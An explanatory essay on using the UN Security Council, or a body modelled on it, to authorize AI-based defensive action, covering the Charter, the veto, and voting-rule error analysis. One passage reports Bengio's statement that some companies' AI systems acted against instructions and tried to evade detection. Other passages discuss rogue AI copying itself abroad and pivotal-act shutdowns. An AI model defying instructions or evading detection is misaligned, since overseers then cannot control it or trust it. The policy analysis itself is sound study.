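# The UN Security Council as a model for authorizing AI-based defense

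## Collective security, the Security Council and AI-based defense

The United Nations Security Council (the Council) is the United Nations (UN) body that can order all member states to impose sanctions and can permit some of them to use force. It has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and any one of them can veto a substantive decision by voting against it. The UN General Assembly, in which every member state sits, elects the other ten for two-year terms.

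Some writers on advanced AI expect that governments will one day need to stop a dangerous AI system, or the people running it, in a country that will not or cannot do so itself. They also expect governments to use AI systems for this. Someone would have to decide when such an operation may go ahead. The Security Council is the obvious body to ask, or to use as a model for a new one, because no other existing body has the legal power to authorize force on behalf of almost every state.

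### Collective security

Collective security is an arrangement in which all members promise to act together against any member or outsider that breaks the peace, so they do not know in advance whom they will have to act against. Members of an alliance such as NATO usually have a fair idea, because they promise to defend each other against outsiders, often with a particular rival in mind. A balance of power needs no promise. States arm themselves and change partners so that none grows strong enough to dominate the rest. Alliances and balances of power both leave a government free to back a friend that started a war, whereas a member of a collective security system has promised to act against that friend.

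Collective security is difficult because members have to agree on who broke the peace and then make sacrifices over disputes that may hardly affect them. Together they also have to be stronger than the offender, which is doubtful when the offender is a great power.

The League of Nations, which began work in 1920, was the first attempt at collective security on a world scale. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, generally required every member present at a meeting of the League's Council or Assembly to agree before that body could decide anything. There were exceptions, but none applied in October 1931, after Japan's army had begun to occupy Manchuria. Thirteen members of the Council voted to call on Japan to withdraw by a fixed date, but Japan's single vote against the resolution defeated it. Sanctions were also weak because each member judged for itself whether another had gone to war in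 breach of the Covenant, and therefore whether it had to impose them.

The UN Charter of 1945 was meant to repair both faults. It gave one small council the job of deciding whether someone had broken the peace, and made the council's decisions binding on all members. It also cut the number of states that could block a decision alone to five. Those five had a veto largely to keep the great powers inside the organization.

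### The Charter's main articles

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars members from threatening or using force against the territory or political independence of any state. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defense. If an armed attack occurs, the victim may fight back and others may help it until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. They must report what they do to the Council immediately. A state that wants to use force for any other reason, without the consent of the country concerned, needs an authorization, which is a Council decision that permits named or willing states to use force for a stated purpose.

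The Council's authority comes from Articles 24 and 25 of the UN Charter. UN members give it primary responsibility for peace, agree that it acts on their behalf, and promise to carry out its decisions, including those they dislike and had no vote on. Under Article 27, a resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and, on anything beyond procedure, no veto from a permanent member. (The article calls for the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but in practice an abstention does not block a resolution.) The elected members have some power too, since any seven Council members can stop a resolution without a veto by withholding their votes.

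Chapter VII of the Charter contains the Council's coercive powers. To use them, the Council first makes a threat determination under Article 39, which is a finding that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. This finding is especially important for events inside one country, because Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement under Chapter VII. The Council may then choose measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport and communications. If it considers these inadequate, it may use force under Article 42. Article 43 was supposed to supply the soldiers, through agreements in which members promised forces to the Council in advance.

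Suppose, then, that the army of country A seizes a port in its neighbor, country B.

B may defend itself immediately, and its allies may join in, because Article 51 does not require them to wait for the Council. B complains to the Council, as any UN member may under Article 35. If B has no seat on the Council, it can still take part in the discussion, without a vote. The Council may send investigators, and it may call for a ceasefire as a provisional measure, without deciding who is in the right. Some members then draft a resolution under Chapter VII that determines that A breached the peace and bans trade with A. The resolution passes with eleven votes in favor, four abstentions and no veto. Every UN member must then apply the ban, including A's biggest customers.

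A stays in the port. The Council's members conclude that sanctions have not worked and vote to authorize force in a second resolution. Because no state ever concluded an Article 43 agreement, the Council has no troops to send. It permits willing states to drive A out and sets their mandate, which is the purpose, limits and duration of what they may do. The Council followed roughly this path after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and took almost four months to authorize force.

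Under Article 27, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is only recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII. If A held a permanent seat, it could veto both resolutions.

### AI services as a means of defense

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) worked out how AI systems might do the defending. He described advanced AI as a growing stock of services, separate systems that each perform a bounded task, whereas much earlier writing had pictured a single agent with its own goals. Sotala (2020), in a glossary entry on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation system, for example, might contain more knowledge of history and chemistry than any person has and still only translate text. Some services could develop further services,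 so overall capability might become very high without anyone building a general-purpose agent.

Security depends on whether strong AI services arrive before dangerous agents. If the services come first, people who later face a dangerous agent will already have planning, design and intelligence systems of comparable strength. Drexler uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "superpower" for an ability in which one agent substantially exceeds the rest of civilization combined, and observes that an agent can have one only if everyone else is weak.

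Drexler's "AI-stable world" requires preparation. AI systems first play attacker and defender against each other in simulation, with simulated physics that favors the attacker, to learn what a defense must withstand. Defenders then deploy the resulting systems before anyone needs them, with far more resources than any likely attacker. Continuous surveillance of physical equipment puts an upper limit on what an untrusted actor could do, and security measures keep threats below a dangerous level. He expects well-designed measures to be fairly mild, but crude ones might require strong interventions or tight limits on the equipment people may own.

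In Drexler's scheme, people would stay in charge of strategy. He argues that speed matters most in tactical reactions, which machines can handle, while quality matters more in strategic choices, so officials can deliberate at a human pace among options that AI systems prepare. A body like the Council could fit into this scheme if it approved the policy before the emergency, but would fit much less well if every response needed its own vote.

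Drexler says very little about who would run AI-based defense. He asks the reader to imagine impartial and genuinely defensive services while setting aside the "thorny" questions of what people and governments want. He also leaves open how such a system would relate to constitutions and different legal systems. But rival states would dispute whether the services were impartial, and someone would have to decide which actors were untrusted and therefore subject to surveillance.

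The services may not deserve full trust either. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. A council that authorized defensive AI would accept some risk from the defending system as well as from the target.

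### The pivotal act and Critch's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that bounded, safe systems would not stop other developers from building dangerous ones. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that because chips and algorithms spread, five other developers will have an artificial general intelligence (AGI) able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer has one. He concludes that while few groups have AGI, one of them must use it for a pivotal act, a single decisive action that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI.

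His usual example is to burn all GPUs, the graphics chips developers use to train AI. He offers it as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would take, and as a test that many alignment proposals fail, but he does not recommend doing it. He also denies that any weak pivotal act exists. He thinks a system that can stop every other AI project in the world is dangerous for that reason alone, and that if a safe method were available, people could use it today without waiting for AI.

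Drexler and Yudkowsky differ partly on technical questions, but much of their disagreement is political. Drexler assumes that defenders can prepare unopposed and with enormous resources, while Yudkowsky assumes a developer with a short lead whom the rest of the world has declined to help. Drexler's assumptions would seem much more reasonable if governments could agree early on a common defense.

AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a different argument against the pivotal act in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe system eventually. But he doesn't think it follows that the first successful lab should forcibly shut down the rest through hacking, hardware sabotage, mass media campaigns or threats. He argues that a lab with surprising capabilities can instead demonstrate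 them to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. He also argues that planning a forcible shutdown does damage long before anyone carries it out. Rival labs that learn of the plan will fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will race harder. The lab's own staff will feel pressure to act before competitors can defend themselves.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, which wreck electronics without explosives. The emergencies he has in mind are an AGI that has leaked onto the internet and an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. But he opposes AGI labs planning to build and use such tools themselves. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argues for changing course through many acts by many people and institutions,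 which requires more coordination but may involve less extreme risks.

Critch does not name the body that would give orders on behalf of "humanity," though. One reader replied to the first post that calling this the UN's job does little good if nobody can persuade the UN to care, and called that the biggest crux of the disagreement. This objection looks weaker now than it did in 2022, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Council alongside Bengio in September 2026. The Council can evidently be persuaded to listen, but that does not mean it could reach a decision.

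### What defensive action might consist of

AI-based defensive action is the use of AI services to detect, disable or contain a dangerous AI system or those running it, including on another state's territory. The term covers a wide range of actions, many of which need no authorization. Whether an action needs authorization depends mostly on whether it intrudes on a state that has not agreed to it.

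| Action | Does it need the Council? |
|---|---|
| Shared monitoring of chips, training runs and incidents | No, if the states concerned agree to it |
| Defending one's own networks, or shutting down a system at home | No; domestic law governs it |
| Refusing to sell chips or computing services to a country | Usually not, but only the Council can oblige all UN members to join in |
| Secretly entering a foreign computer system to watch an AI project | Governments disagree about the law |
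| Disabling a foreign data center by cyberattack | Yes, if the damage amounts to a use of force and self-defense does not apply; governments disagree about lesser damage |
| Destroying a foreign data center with missiles or drones | Yes, unless self-defense applies |

Most of the current diplomacy falls in the row on monitoring. Xinhua reports that at the September 2026 meeting, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess the most advanced models. States can set up all of these measures by agreement.

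Intrusion is a harder case. Suppose an AI system in a data center in country A is copying itself onto machines abroad. If A's government asks for help, foreign specialists may come in and switch the system off without a Council vote. If A refuses, and the system has already harmed country B on the scale of an armed attack, B can at least argue self-defense, although lawyers dispute whether that right extends to attacks that no state directed. But A might also refuse before any such harm has occurred, when a developer there is only training a system that other governments believe will be uncontrollable. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defense if an armed attack occurs. Some governments read it to cover an attack about to begin, but a training run is far from that. A forcible shutdown would then need the Council's authorization, and this is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Critch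 most.

The UN Charter does not clearly cover every means of attack. Article 41, on measures short of armed force, includes interrupting "other means of communication", so the Council could fairly clearly order states to cut a data center's network links. Article 42 covers action by air, sea and land forces, and was written in 1945 without malicious code in mind. An operation that erased the data center's models or ruined its chips does not fit neatly under either article, but the Council could probably authorize it by invoking Chapter VII as a whole and describing what it permits. Without such a decision, the law is unclear, and even permanent members disagree about it. The French government has said that hostile cyber operations with effects on French territory can breach France's sovereignty, while the British government has denied that a separate rule of sovereignty prohibits cyber operations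 below the threshold of unlawful intervention.

### Using the Council and copying it

The Council's design may not suit decisions about AI-based defense. It gives five states a veto and binds the rest. Its members must agree that a threat exists before they can act, and they then rely on volunteers to carry out the action. With AI, the threat may be software that a private company owns and few outsiders can inspect. It may also be located in a country with a veto. The United States and China both have one, and Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes them as the two dominant players in AI development.

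People who propose the Council as a model can mean one of two things, and each faces different objections. The first is that governments would bring a dangerous AI system to the existing Council, as they would an invasion, and the Council would act under the current Charter. This would need no new treaty, and a decision would bind nearly every state at once.

So far the Council has mostly talked about AI. On 31 December 2025, four of its members issued a joint statement in which they recalled the Council's responsibility for peace but took no position on governing AI. In *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center (2026) attributes the careful wording to a split among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance. The permanent members showed some of their differences in September 2026, as Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.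 France's foreign minister called for common rules within the UN, and Britain's foreign minister wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and its makers transparent. China's ambassador appealed for international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. The American speaker said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and the Russian speaker wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that two months later the Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged the Council to work toward a multilateral framework for AI risk with independent oversight.

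*Aware but Unwired* (2026), a study by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, makes clear that the Council is far from acting on this. The Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct. It has no structured access to technical expertise on AI, and its members have barely worked out when AI would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39. According to the study, the permanent members are unlikely to agree even on a new subsidiary body for AI. It recommends adapting what exists, for example through regular briefings and a clearer account of how Article 39 applies. These steps are sensible but would leave the Council a long way from ordering a shutdown.

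The other possibility is to create a new body that copies some of the Council's rules and changes others. Its founders could seat different states, drop or weaken the veto, and require technical evidence before a vote. The new body would lack the Council's reach, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, cites a UN advisory body's finding that seven wealthy countries belong to all of the prominent AI governance efforts it examined, while more than a hundred states belong to none.

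A new body might not need the Council to deal with its own members, since they could agree by treaty to inspections and even forced shutdowns on their own soil. A state that stayed out would not have agreed to any of this, and Article 2(4) would protect it from the new body's members as it does from anyone else. Even regional organizations may not take enforcement action without the Council's authorization, under Article 53. If the new body's members voted to destroy a data center in a non-member country, the body would still have to take the matter to the Council unless it could claim self-defense.

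## Whose consent is needed: permanent seats and the veto

The requirement of nine votes and no veto is the same for every decision beyond procedure, whether the Council is calling for a ceasefire, banning trade or authorizing an invasion. (Until 1965, when an amendment added four elected seats, the threshold was seven votes out of eleven.)

Procedural decisions also take nine votes, but nobody can veto them. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a digest of the Council's practice up to 1954, lists adding an item to the agenda among the decisions the Council treated as procedural without objection. So if nine members wanted to discuss an accident at an American AI laboratory, the United States could not prevent the discussion.

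### Why an abstention does not block

The words "concurring votes" in Article 27 seem to require all five permanent members to vote yes. The future permanent members gave that impression in 1945, and some early legal commentaries agreed, according to *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020). But the Council departed from this reading within a year. According to a memorandum that circulated in the US State Department in April 1946, a permanent member had to be present and register its disagreement to block a resolution. Later that month, the Soviet representative, who disliked a draft resolution on Franco's Spain, remarked that a vote against it would make adoption impossible. He abstained, and the Council declared the resolution adopted.

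South Africa challenged this practice a quarter of a century later. The Council had asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, and South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The judges rejected this objection in the *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*, usually known as the Namibia opinion. They noted that the rulings of Council presidents and the positions of the permanent members had long and consistently treated a voluntary abstention as no bar to adoption, and that UN members in general had accepted this. They wrote that a permanent member that wants to stop a resolution "has only to cast a negative vote".

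The judges relied on the Council's past practice and hardly at all on the wording of Article 27. This matters for anyone who hopes to adapt the Council, because formally amending the article requires all five permanent members to ratify the change, while changing the practice requires only that they acquiesce.

The Council requires fairly little of a permanent member, which only has to refrain from objecting. In December 1973 the Council adopted a resolution on a Middle East peace conference with ten votes, all from elected members. Four permanent members abstained and China did not take part. In January 2020 a resolution on aid crossings into Syria passed although France was the only permanent member to vote for it. China abstained in November 1990, when the Council authorized force against Iraq. A government could likewise let an operation against a dangerous AI project go ahead without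 having to defend it at home or to the country concerned.

### The bargain of 1945

The great powers had settled on a veto well before most other governments saw a draft of the Charter. By the Moscow conference of October 1943, it was clear that the Soviet Union would accept a collective security system only if it required great-power unanimity, according to the Global Governance Forum's *The birth of the United Nations*. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. Fifty governments then worked out the rest of the Charter in San Francisco between April and June.

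Smaller states mostly accepted that a great power could veto the use of force, but they objected to a veto over peaceful settlement, where the Council only investigates a dispute and recommends a solution. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a secret telegram home from two ministers leading Australia's delegation, describes how New Zealand asked the sponsoring governments (Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States) to say precisely which decisions the veto covered. Only the British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, answered at that point, giving his personal opinion that a veto could not stop an inquiry into a dispute. But Britain and the United States refused to reopen the formula, and a committee voted 23 to 3 to let a drafting group clarify the language without changing it, according to *Heated Debate*, a press report of the time in Papers Past.

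On 7 June the four sponsors issued a joint statement in which they conceded less than Cadogan had. They argued that an investigation might start a chain of events ending in enforcement, so the veto had to apply from the investigation onward. They also held that a permanent member could veto the preliminary decision on whether a question was procedural. The Soviet Union used both powers in May 1948 to stop an inquiry into the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. A permanent member today could try the same to block a proposal to send inspectors to an AI developer.

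Australia's amendment to exempt conciliation from the veto came to a vote in June. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, had already warned his government that it could not get the necessary two-thirds majority. The amendment lost, with ten votes in favor, twenty against, fifteen abstentions and five delegations absent. In his cable after the vote, Evatt took the result as evidence that the conference generally approved of his position, since Belgium, Canada, India and others that abstained had earlier declared their support. That reading was generous, given that twice as many delegations voted against the amendment as for it, but the abstentions do suggest that many governments disliked the veto and still preferred it to losing the great powers. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, had told delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, and had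 torn up a copy of the Charter in front of them to show that they would have defeated it too.

The smaller states did gain from the compromise. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) argues that it significantly limited the veto's reach, which allowed the UN to become a place for discussion and eventually for persuasion.

### The case for the veto

The American political scientist Inis Claude, writing in the 1950s and 1960s, gave what is probably the best defense of the veto. He thought it better for the Council to be stalemated than for a majority to use it against a great power that strongly opposed the action, since the likely result was a world war. Winning a vote does not make the majority stronger than the state it outvoted. If there had been no veto in 1950 and a majority had ordered sanctions and then force against the Soviet Union, every UN member would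 have been legally bound to help, and would have had to choose between a third world war and open defiance of the Charter. In Claude's view, the founders knew that collective security could not work against a great power, and designed the system not to operate in that case.

The veto also helped keep the great powers in the UN. The United States never joined the League of Nations, Germany, Italy and Japan left it, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939. No permanent member has left the UN. In *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges*, Wang (2025), the president of a Chinese think tank, treats the veto as a condition of the victors' participation, although he also blames it for the Council's present paralysis. It is hard to say how much the veto contributed, because the permanent members have other reasons to stay.

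The standard reply is almost as old as the Charter. An early explainer from the American Historical Association reports that critics called the whole structure of peace an illusion if one of the five could prevent sanctions against itself or against a smaller nation it favored. Claude's argument answers the first part of this complaint fairly well, since sanctions or force against a permanent member might lead to a great war. It answers the second part badly, because a permanent member may be willing to veto a resolution on behalf of a friend for whom it would never go to war, and the veto then protects an aggressor without preventing anything worse.

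### How much power the rule gives each member

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure a committee member's voting power in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In their model, members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The member that first gives the supporters enough votes to win is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal, so the indices of all members add up to 1.

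For today's Council, start with an elected member. It can be pivotal only if it joins ninth, with all five permanent members and exactly three of the nine other elected members ahead of it. It joins ninth in one order out of fifteen. The eight members ahead of it could then be any of the 3,003 groups of eight that one can form from the other fourteen, and 84 of those groups have the right composition (the number of ways to choose three elected members from nine). So:

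Elected member: (1/15) × (84/3,003) ≈ 0.0019

The ten elected members together have about 0.0186, which leaves 0.9814 for the permanent five:

Permanent member: 0.9814/5 ≈ 0.196

By this measure a permanent member has about 105 times the power of an elected one. But the calculation counts a permanent member's abstention as a veto. This matches Article 27 as written, but the Council's practice has since changed its meaning. Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *Models and reality*, complained that nearly all the literature on voting power made this mistake, and wondered whether scholars had seen in the rules what their theory led them to expect.

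A later paper, *Voting Power in the UN Security Council* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2014), works out both versions with a different measure, the Banzhaf index. The index counts the combinations of votes in which a member could change the result by changing its own vote, then expresses each member's count as a share of the total. For the version with abstention, Felsenthal and Machover assume that a permanent member is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, which they admit is debatable.

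| | Abstention counts as a veto | Abstention does not block |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of votes that pass a resolution | 848 of 32,768 (2.6%) | 9,949 of 248,832 (4.0%) |
| Banzhaf index of a permanent member | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| Banzhaf index of an elected member | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Share of passing combinations that one permanent member could defeat | 100% | 100% |
| Share of passing combinations that one elected member could defeat | 10% | 30% |

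The ratio of a permanent member's power to an elected member's falls from about ten to one to about two to one. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, adds that a third index gives 2.5 to 1 even when abstention counts as a veto, and that critics and supporters of the Council can each pick the index that suits them.

The fourth row of the table matters most for the authorization of force. Allowing abstention gives elected members more influence, because the Council then needs their votes more often to reach nine. It does not reduce a permanent member's power to block a resolution by voting no. None of these indices accounts for what governments want, so they treat a Russian vote on Ukraine as equally likely to go either way.

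### Errors under different voting rules

Whether it is good to require consent from many parties depends on how often those parties are wrong. In an example with invented numbers, five states must decide whether to act against a suspected threat. Each state judges independently, and approves action with probability 0.9 if the threat is real and 0.2 if it is a false alarm.

| Approvals required | Real threats acted on | False alarms acted on |
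|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 0.03% |
| Any four | 92% | 0.7% |
| Any three | 99% | 5.8% |
| Any two | Nearly 100% | 26% |
| Any one | Nearly 100% | 67% |

The values in the top row are 0.9 and 0.2, each raised to the fifth power. The bottom row depends on how often all five states hold back. On a false alarm, each state holds back with probability 0.8, so all five hold back only 33% of the time.

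The figure reaches 67% even though each state is fairly careful on its own. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, and each has a slightly different estimate of its value, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for everybody. The more actors there are, the further that estimate is likely to be from the truth. With ten such states instead of five, at least one would act on 89% of false alarms. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which an actor in this position gives weight to the fact that others could have acted and did not. Under this principle, a government that believes it alone has seen the danger should ask why four others with comparable information disagree.

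The paper also notes that the curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something that needs them all. The permanent members are in this position. When all five must agree, the most reluctant one decides, and in the example, the group ignores 41% of real threats under this rule.

Much of that disadvantage disappears when a single refusal can no longer block action. The four-of-five rule acts on 92% of real threats and on fewer than one false alarm in a hundred. Research on Council reform offers some support for this change. Gould and Rablen (2017), in *Reform of the United Nations Security Council*, compared eight proposed changes to the Council's rules by how equally they would spread influence among the world's citizens and how well decisions would respond to what citizens want. Only one, requiring two negative votes from permanent members for a veto, improved on the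 present rule in both respects. Wang proposes a similar rule, under which large majorities in an expanded Council and the General Assembly could override one permanent member but not two.

### Shared evidence, friends and rivals

Real governments do not judge independently. Suppose that half the time all five rely on the same intelligence report and vote alike, and that otherwise they judge separately as before. Requiring unanimity would then lead them to act on 75% of real threats, up from 59%, but also on 10% of false alarms, more than 300 times the earlier figure. When all five votes rest on one report, their agreement is little better evidence than a single vote. This is likely to be a serious problem with AI, because few governments could examine a foreign developer's model themselves, and most would depend on the same handful of companies and institutes.

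Members' interests can weaken a voting rule more than shared evidence does. Suppose one of the five states hosts the dangerous project and always votes against action. Under unanimity, the group never acts. Under the four-of-five rule, it acts on 66% of real threats, since the other four must all agree, and it never acts if the host has one loyal ally in the group. A simple majority is less affected. It needs three of the other four votes, so the group still acts on 95% of real threats and 2.7% of false alarms. If an ally always sides with the host, those figures fall to 73% and 0.8%.

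A rival might also be biased toward approval, voting for any strike that set back a competitor's AI industry. If the host always votes no, the rival always votes yes and the other three judge honestly, majority rule leads to action on 97% of real threats and about 10% of false alarms. A veto completely protects the host against such a rival, which is one reason a state with a leading AI industry would insist on one.

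### Unequal costs of error

The percentages do not show which rule is best, because missing a threat and striking by mistake may do very different amounts of harm. Let *r* be the probability that an alarm is real, *M* the harm from a missed threat and *S* the harm from a mistaken strike. The expected loss from a rule is then:

*r* × *M* × (share of real threats missed) + (1 − *r*) × *S* × (share of false alarms acted on)

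This comparison uses the original five independent states and assumes that half of all alarms are real. Moving from unanimity to four of five catches another 33 of every hundred real threats and adds about 0.64 mistaken strikes per hundred false alarms. That is worth doing unless a mistaken strike is more than 51 times as bad as a missed threat. Moving from four to three is worth doing if a miss is at least 0.7 times as bad as a mistaken strike, and moving from three to two if a miss is at least about 25 times as bad. Letting any one state act alone is worth doing only if a miss is more than 900 times as bad, because it catches hardly any more threats and adds many mistaken strikes.

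So unanimity is hard to defend on these numbers unless a mistaken strike would be a catastrophe. Claude believed it would be if the target were a great power. His argument and the critics' are partly about which row of the table the Council should choose and partly about who the target is.

### Whose consent matters for AI

A permanent seat on the Council gives a state the legal power to veto an operation's authorization. Other states may be able to block an operation in practice, by withholding something it needs or by threatening to retaliate. For AI, the assets that give states this practical power are the companies that build the most capable systems, the factories and machines that produce advanced chips, and nuclear weapons.

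| State or territory | Main assets | Permanent seat? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading AI developers, chip design, nuclear weapons | Yes |
| China | Leading AI developers, its own chip industry, nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Russia | Nuclear weapons | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | Nuclear weapons, smaller AI industries | Yes |
| Taiwan | Factories that make most of the most advanced AI chips | No, and it is not a UN member |
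| Netherlands | The only company selling the lithography machines for such chips | No |
| South Korea and Japan | Memory chips, chipmaking materials and equipment | No |
| India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan | Nuclear weapons | No |

Vetoes match AI capability well among the leading states but poorly below them. The United States and China, which have the leading developers, both have a veto, but nobody in the chip supply chain outside those two countries does. The other three vetoes belong to states whose claim rests mostly on nuclear weapons. Vetoes match population no better. Gould and Rablen found that the permanent members have between 3.8 times (China) and 21.3 times (the United Kingdom) the representation they would have if every citizen had an equal say.

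Permanent seats have never tracked power closely. The founders signed the Charter three weeks before the first nuclear test, so the five permanent members did not get their seats for having nuclear weapons, and they did not all have them until 1964. From 1949 to 1971, the government in Taipei held China's seat and its veto while a rival government ruled the mainland. The Council survived this, though at the time it was mostly a forum for the Cold War and rarely authorized force.

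How much the mismatch matters depends on the operation. A chip embargo would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, since any of them could keep selling. Their consent matters much less if the target already has its chips and governments want to shut down a running data center quickly. The most important consent is then that of the host and of any nuclear-armed state prepared to defend it. Russia's veto makes sense on Claude's grounds if the data center is in Russia or a close Russian ally. Russia could also veto an operation against a data center in Brazil, but the danger of a great-power war hardly justifies that.

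Giving a veto to everyone whose cooperation matters would make it hard to act. If the twelve UN members in the table each had a veto and voted as in the earlier example, they would act on just 28% of real threats. By Abe's measure of how unequally a rule spreads power, adding a sixth veto holder to the Council would make power slightly less concentrated, although it would also make action harder. Abe points out that concentration and ease of decision are separate matters. If only the United States and China had to agree, as on the two-state Executive Council in one model treaty, they would act on 81% of real threats and 4% of false alarms. That assumes they judge honestly, which is doubtful when each is the most likely target of the other's accusations.

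A new body would also have to decide how states gain or lose a veto. Naming the veto holders in a treaty would repeat the mistake of the 1945 UN Charter, and AI capability may shift much faster than military power did. The treaty could instead set a test, such as holding a certain share of the world's advanced chips. But this would give a state just below the threshold a strong reason to buy more chips, which would encourage the race the body was supposed to restrain.

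### Missed threats and mistaken strikes in AI

The argument for requiring fewer consents is that a missed rogue AI could be far worse than anything the Council has dealt with. Yudkowsky and Critch both think such a system could kill everyone. People can rebuild a data center destroyed by mistake and compensate its owners, but they can't compensate those who died in it. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, the formula above favors requiring three of five consents when a miss is between about 70 and 2,500 times as bad as a mistaken strike, and two of five when it is between about 2,500 and 90,000 times as bad. Human extinction would be far more than 90,000 times as bad as a mistaken strike that killed a few hundred people, so the formula would then let any state act alone.

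That conclusion is a reason to doubt the formula, which assumes that a justified strike works and does no harm. A strike on a data center in China, Russia or the United States could start a nuclear war whether or not the alarm was real, which reduces the benefit of acting on a true alarm and greatly increases the harm of acting on a false one. The formula also treats each alarm as a separate event, although governments would learn from earlier ones. If any state could legally attack a suspicious AI project, developers would hide and fortify their projects and race to finish them before an attack. Critch made this point about private laboratories, and it applies at least as strongly to states.

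The risk of a mistaken strike also grows with each false alarm. With five independent judges, ten false alarms carry a 45% chance of at least one mistaken strike under a three-of-five rule, compared with 0.3% under unanimity. A council that wrongly refuses to authorize a strike can vote again days later with better evidence, but it can't call back a missile. This gives slow, demanding rules a real advantage when a threat develops over months, but not when an AI system can copy itself around the world before the second vote.

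When the target is in a state that cannot retaliate on a large scale, missing a rogue AI would probably do more harm than a mistaken strike, and letting a single member veto action is too dangerous. When the target is in a nuclear-armed state, the two harms are much closer in size, and no voting rule could safely replace that state's agreement. The number of consents required should also depend on the measure. Cutting a data center's network links for a week does limited harm if the alarm was false, so two or three consents out of five might be enough, while bombing the same building should take more. The Council cannot make this distinction in its votes, because Article 27 sets the same threshold for disconnecting a data center for a week as for going to war.

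## States without a veto: binding decisions, exclusion and legitimacy

In any given year, 178 of the UN's 193 members have no seat on the Council but must still carry out its decisions. If the Council ordered every country to stop supplying a dangerous AI project with chips, the Netherlands would have to comply even if it had played no part in the decision.

### How the Council binds states that did not vote

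A resolution usually mixes orders with advice. Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out what the Council "decides", but they may decline what it only "urges" or "recommends". The difference is not always obvious, so the International Court of Justice held in its Namibia opinion that it should be judged from the wording, the debates and the Charter articles the Council invoked. Under Article 103, Charter obligations override those under any other treaty.

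Libya tested these rules in 1992. The United States and Britain wanted it to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya answered that an aviation treaty allowed it to try them at home, and asked the Court for protection. Three days after the hearings closed, the Council voted ten to none, with five abstentions, to impose an arms embargo and ban flights to and from Libya. The Court then refused Libya's request because the duty to obey the Council appeared to override the treaty.

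African governments mostly enforced the UN flight ban on Libya for six years. In June 1998, the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial of the Lockerbie suspects in a neutral country. In August, the two governments agreed to a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law. The ban was still legally binding, but states without a veto had shown that together they could make such a decision very hard to enforce. A worldwide chip embargo would also depend on customs officers in dozens of countries that had no vote on it.

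### Laws for every state: resolutions 1373 and 1540

Until 2001 the Council mostly gave orders about a particular country or conflict. Resolution 1373, adopted unanimously seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, had no target country and no end date. It ordered every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven, and it told governments to report to a new committee within ninety days. Much of the text came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified. Governments normally choose whether to join a treaty, but in a meeting that lasted a few minutes the Council made this one's main duties binding on all of them.

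Resolution 1540 (2004) did something similar for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire these weapons, and to guard related materials and control their export. This time the sponsors consulted for months, and about fifty governments spoke in an open debate.

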